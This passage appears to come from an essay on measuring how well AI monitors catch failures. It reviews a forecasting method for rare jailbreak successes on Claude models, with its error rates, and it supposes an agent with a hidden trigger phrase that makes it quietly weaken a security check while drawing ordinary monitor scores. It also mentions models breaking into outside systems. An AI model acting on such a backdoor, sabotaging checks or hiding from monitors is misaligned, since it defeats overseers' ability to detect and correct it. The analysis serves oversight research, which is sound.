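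Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This rose to 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

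The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large may not have mattered. In a smaller test with actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's success rate would exceed 50%.

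A tenfold error is tolerable when deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but it's too large for measuring a catch rate. If a developer expects 250 failures and the detector has caught 50, the catch rate appears to be 20%. But if the true number of failures could be anywhere from 50 to 2,500, the catch rate could be from 2% to 100%.

The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Attackers who learn from failed attempts or customers who start using the model for something new would violate this assumption. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas the busiest models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

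### Unknown failures with ordinary scores

Suppose an agent behaves well unless a file contains a certain phrase, in which case it weakens a security check in a way nobody has thought to look for. The monitor gives these sessions ordinary scores, so a guided audit rarely selects them. The cheap judge passes them with high confidence, so the experts seldom see them. A forecast based on a thousand files without the phrase extrapolates the wrong trend, because the ten worst of those files are unrelated to the agent's hidden behaviour. Searching for the phrase may be as hopeless as searching for an input that produces the hash.

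Random review has only a small chance of finding such sessions. If 100 of them are among the 990,000 with low scores, reviewing 1,500 at random finds at least one only 14% of the time. A 95% chance requires reviewing about 30,000 sessions, or 300,000 if only ten such sessions exist. Even then, the reviewer has to notice that the weakened check is a failure.

It therefore makes sense to label some random cases that look ordinary, even though most will contain no failure. Finding one failure can be far more useful than its effect on the estimated catch rate suggests, because once developers know what it looks like, they can search all their stored records for similar ones, as Anthropic did after its models broke into outside systems.
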